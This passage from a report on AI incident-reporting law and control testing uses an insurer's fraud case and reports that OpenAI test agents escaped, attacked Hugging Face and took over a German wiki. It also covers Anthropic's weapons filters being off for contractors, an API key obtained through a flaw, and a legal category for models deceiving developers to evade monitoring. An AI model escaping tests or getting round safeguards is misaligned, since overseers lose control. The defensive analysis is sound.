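The control in the last row is fully documented but doesn't work. Without the test column, an auditor who read the contract would probably have passed it.

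### Duties of a company that uses AI

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The insurer built its claims assistant on a bought-in model, so it is probably the assistant's provider as well as its deployer, though not the model's provider.

Besides training its staff, the insurer must, as a provider, make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, most of the Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August as planned. The Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, only gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images and sound.

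The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or set prices for life and health insurance. The Act does not list motor insurance claims as a high-risk use. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It requires an organisation to tell the data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the international law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the definition of a breach has never depended on a human attacker and includes accidents. If the assistant sends an address to the wrong customer, that is therefore a breach even if nobody tricked the assistant. The organisation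 can report in stages, so it shouldn't wait to finish its investigation before reporting.

Financial firms must also report major incidents under DORA. Organisations covered by NIS2 must report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of them, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

These deadlines may change. On 21 October EU governments agreed to seek a 96-hour limit under the GDPR and to require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Each country would also have a single entry point for reports under different laws. Negotiations will start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, the insurer should keep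 working to the 72-hour limit.

### Did the high-risk delay also move incident reporting?

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, an article in the Polish legal newspaper Gazeta Prawna, lists the kinds of harm that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

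The European Commission expected these rules to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Omnibus then delayed the high-risk rules, and lawyers can read its effect on Article 73 in two ways.

The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73, on incident reporting, is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, listed incident reporting among the requirements for high-risk systems and described all of them as delayed.

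Two details support Pinsent Masons' reading in practice. The rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part of the Act. The Omnibus also amended Article 111, so that the high-risk regime covers a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every high-risk system in use in December 2026 will have been on the market before the new date. The reporting duty therefore seems to be formally in force but to bind hardly anyone until December 2027.

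No court has confirmed this, and a provider of recruitment software, for example, might reasonably report a serious incident anyway. The Commission's guidance won't settle the matter soon, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank and financial supervisor, still listed it as a draft in August. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft treats an indirect link between the AI and the harm as enough for a serious incident. A wrong medical analysis would count even if the harm came only after a doctor had acted on it.

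A health insurer that uses AI to set prices might eventually have less to report. Under Article 73(9) of the EU AI Act, providers that already have equivalent EU reporting duties need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties, and DORA's reporting duties may count as equivalent.

### Duties of frontier developers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, as HSF Kramer notes.

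Developers can show that they meet their legal duties by following a code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The code also requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the provider must describe how it assigns them in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The insurer's register lists one owner per control. A developer's register should also name who monitors the control and who checks it independently,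 because owners have little incentive to look for faults in their own work.

European law does not clearly cover agents that escape during a test. The AI Act exempts research and testing of models that are not on the market, but not real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure which rules apply when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never released, and Article 55 duties begin only when a model goes on the market.

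OpenAI nevertheless told the AI Office about the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the law required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. OpenAI also reported that its agents had taken over a German wiki. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm there, so TNW sees no obvious reporting deadline for such an event.

Three US states have laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has SB 315. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours.

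All three laws share the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to a catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights and nobody was injured, the developer could have nothing to report under these laws. The EU's code would require a report of such a theft within five days.

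The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack meets all these conditions. The test was designed to provoke hacking, not an attack on a real company. But it is hard to prove that the agents meant to deceive OpenAI, and harder to show that an attack with little financial harm increased the risk of mass casualties. A developer often can't judge such questions until it has investigated, yet a reporting duty is supposed to produce that information. The reports also need to contain little more than the date and a short summary.

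A developer's register should also show when a lawyer last checked each row. California enacted further AI laws in September 2026, so a row that was correct in the summer may already be out of date.

### The false payments on one timeline

In the invented example of fraud at the insurer, an analyst had found 40 false payments by 09:10 on the Tuesday. Suppose the data protection officer's check at 11:30 also shows that the assistant sent one customer's address to another customer.

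The address makes the incident a personal data breach under the GDPR. DORA needs more thought, because only major incidents are reportable. Broadly, an incident is major if it affects critical services and also involves either a malicious intrusion that could lead to data losses or at least two effects above set thresholds. The insurer's result is surprising for a fraud that cost 960 euros:

- Claims handling is a core part of the insurer's licensed business, so the incident affects a critical service.
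- The threshold for transactions is 10 per cent of the daily average. The 40 false payments are about half of the assistant's usual 82 a day.
- The threshold for duration is 24 hours. The first hostile emails arrived the previous Thursday.
- The threshold for costs is 100,000 euros, which the incident doesn't come near.

Two thresholds are enough, so the insurer should treat the incident as major. It might argue that the transaction count should use all claims payments, including those made by handlers, but it would have to make that case to its supervisor after missing a deadline.

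| Time | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:10 | The analyst recognises the fraud, and on a cautious count both clocks start | GDPR, DORA |
| Tuesday 11:30 | The data protection officer finds the misdirected address | GDPR |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The CISO classifies the incident as major | DORA |
| Tuesday 18:00 | First notice due to the financial supervisor, four hours after classification | DORA |
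| Wednesday 09:10 | Latest time for that notice if classification had taken longer, 24 hours after awareness | DORA |
| Friday 09:10 | Report due to the data protection authority | GDPR |
| Friday 18:00 | Second report due to the supervisor, 72 hours after the first notice | DORA |
| A month after the second report | Final report due to the supervisor | DORA |

The other laws don't apply. NIS2 doesn't cover insurers, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 55 and the three American laws cover the developers of powerful models. A hospital with the same problem would be under NIS2 instead of DORA, and if the incident was significant, its early warning would be due on Wednesday at 09:10.

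If the GDPR changes that EU governments want are adopted, the Friday morning deadline will move to Saturday, and one misdirected address will probably not need a report.

Two deadlines fall on Tuesday or early Wednesday, while the same people are preparing to restart the assistant. The data protection officer should write the notice to the insurer from a half-completed draft prepared in advance, so that the AI security lead only has to supply facts.

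### What an auditor can verify

Organisations can follow voluntary standards as well as laws. They are worth more to outsiders when somebody independent can check the result.

| Standard | Position in December 2026 | What an auditor can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Whether the organisation has compared itself with the draft's outcomes | Almost everything else, because the final text may differ |
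| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard since 2023, with certificates from accredited bodies | Whether the company has an AI policy, assigns roles, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects faults | Whether a particular control stops an attack |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Published in 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 areas | Specific controls, one at a time | Whether the company's answers are true, if it only assesses itself |

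The Cyber AI Profile is the most relevant to security but the least finished. The comment period for the draft by Megas and colleagues closed on 30 January 2026. In mid-November NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile* (SI is the term US agencies now use), still listed the status as reviewing comments. Participants at a January workshop raised the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms and worked examples (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. Auditors will probably find that easier to use than the profile, because a control is simpler to check than a general outcome.

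ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how a company manages AI. A certified company could still run an agent with far too many permissions if it had assessed the risk and signed off on it. The insurer should ask its model supplier for the certificate's scope statement as well as the certificate, because a certificate for the supplier's main service might not cover a test platform or a contractor's tools.

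The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix suits the insurer's register best because its entries are specific enough to use as rows. Self-assessment against the matrix costs little, but the reliability of the answers depends on the person filling in the form.

A White House accord of 29 September 2026 would extend outside checks to the largest developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. Its value depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they publish their findings.

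Outside reviewers can disagree with a developer. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written with access to unpublished material, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. But METR reviewed only the section on AI that automates research, and the report's most embarrassing error concerned weapons filters.

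### Filters that were off for eleven months

Since May 2025, Anthropic has used classifiers, separate models that check conversations, to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The technology site TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises what the company disclosed in its August risk report.

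About 50,000 people had access to the model and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even those seeking known chemical or biological weapons. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

The cause was a single software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so a dangerous request left no entry to review. Staff checking the filter's records would have seen no alarms from those platforms, just as they would if the filter were working and nobody had made a dangerous request.

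After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-team exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-team transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

The check is reassuring, but TNW's account mentions no human review of the transcripts the model had passed as harmless, so the number of harmful ones it missed is unknown. Anthropic concluded that other similar faults had become more likely.

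Anthropic published its February risk report while the filters were off. The report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since raised its risk estimate for that period from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the 186-page document on the security blog ai.rud.is, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. It was quiet in that most press coverage led on something else, but Anthropic published the fault when it could have withheld it.

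An outside tip revealed a related failure in April. A few contractors had used a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Mythos Preview ran without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the same day, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

An outside audit might have found the filter gap, but only if the auditor had asked for every route to the model. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so by August, according to TNW. Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages and code. The 24-minute review found the section it covered largely faithful, but criticised one part as too reassuring and objected to the removal of an informative incident. These criticisms were useful, but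 a review by the developer's own model does not replace an independent audit.

The fault also matters legally. HSF Kramer expects disputes over escaped agents to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. A register should therefore give every switched-off safeguard its own row, with the name of the person who allowed it and the date it switches back on automatically.

### Testing controls continuously

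Continuous testing means that software tries to break a control every day or so and reports the result. Suppose a software update resets the assistant's payment limit from 500 euros to 5,000. If attackers noticed at once, fraud losses would rise from 54,000 to 540,000 euros a year on the threat model's figures, or about 1,330 euros more a day. A yearly audit would take six months on average to find the fault, with about 243,000 euros in extra losses by then, while a nightly test would find it after half a day on average, with extra losses of less than 700 euros.

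The insurer's script could do the following each night:

1. Order a payment of 501 euros to an account that the insurer owns.
2. Ask for a decoy policy from the wrong email address.
3. Try to delete a line from the log.
4. Check that the system refused each request, recorded it and alerted an analyst.

The script has to run on the live system, because a flag may be set differently on a test copy. Step 4 has three parts because the flag at Anthropic disabled blocking and logging together. A test that checked only for alerts would have found nothing wrong.

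Even a nightly test covers only the routes somebody has listed, and Anthropic had overlooked the contractor platforms. Comparing two totals can reveal a forgotten route. The 133 million exchanges over eleven months came to about 400,000 a day, so if Anthropic had compared the number of exchanges its models answered with the number its filters checked, it would have noticed the difference within days, whichever platform it came from. The insurer can compare the payments that leave its bank with the payments checked against its limit.

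These comparisons also make good measures, because they describe whether a control works.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Payments that the limit checked, divided by payments that left the bank | Anything below 100 per cent |
| Fresh tests | Share of register rows whose control passed a test on schedule | A falling share, or the same row overdue twice |
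| Repair time | Days from a failed test to a passed one | Weeks, for anything that protects money or personal data |
| Expired exceptions | Temporary permissions and switched-off safeguards past their end date | Any at all |
| Time to shut down | Timed in live drills | A longer time than in the last drill |

Companies often count policies written, courses completed and attacks blocked because these numbers are easy to collect. A rise in blocked attacks could mean better filters or more attackers, and a count of zero could mean the filter is off. A measure also stops being useful once it reaches its maximum. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so they no longer detect improvement. If the insurer's assistant passes all 200 nightly test emails for months, staff should replace some of them with new attacks.

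### Does compliance displace security work?

It's easy to see why a team of twelve would object to this paperwork, since anyone filling in a DORA notice has less time to replay the attack. Auditors ask for documents, so staff write them, and a company can score well even if nobody answers its emergency number. New York's Cyber Command, for example, followed the official standards but still lacked basic protections.

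A badly designed legal duty can discourage a company from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company gains by assessing less. They recommend minimum requirements for the assessment, and a simple first notice when a full report would interfere with containing the incident.

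Legal duties often help to fund security work that would otherwise be left out of the budget. At the insurer, the prospect of explaining a leak to two regulators strengthens the case for funding. Reporting duties also give outsiders information they would otherwise never see, such as OpenAI's notices to the AI Office.

How much other work the record-keeping displaces depends on how much of it serves both legal compliance and security. If the register had 30 rows and each took an hour a quarter to check, that would take 120 hours a year, about a third of the data protection officer's time for governance. If each law had its own spreadsheet, with the same log store described three times, the checks would take much longer without improving security.

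For each row, the insurer can ask whether it would keep the control if no law required it. It would keep the record lookup, the logs and the emergency number. It might drop the line that tells customers they are writing to an AI, because that line protects customers more than the insurer. If staff spent most of their compliance hours on rows like that one while faults found in testing went unfixed for weeks, the objection would apply to the insurer, and it should simplify those rows before hiring anyone.
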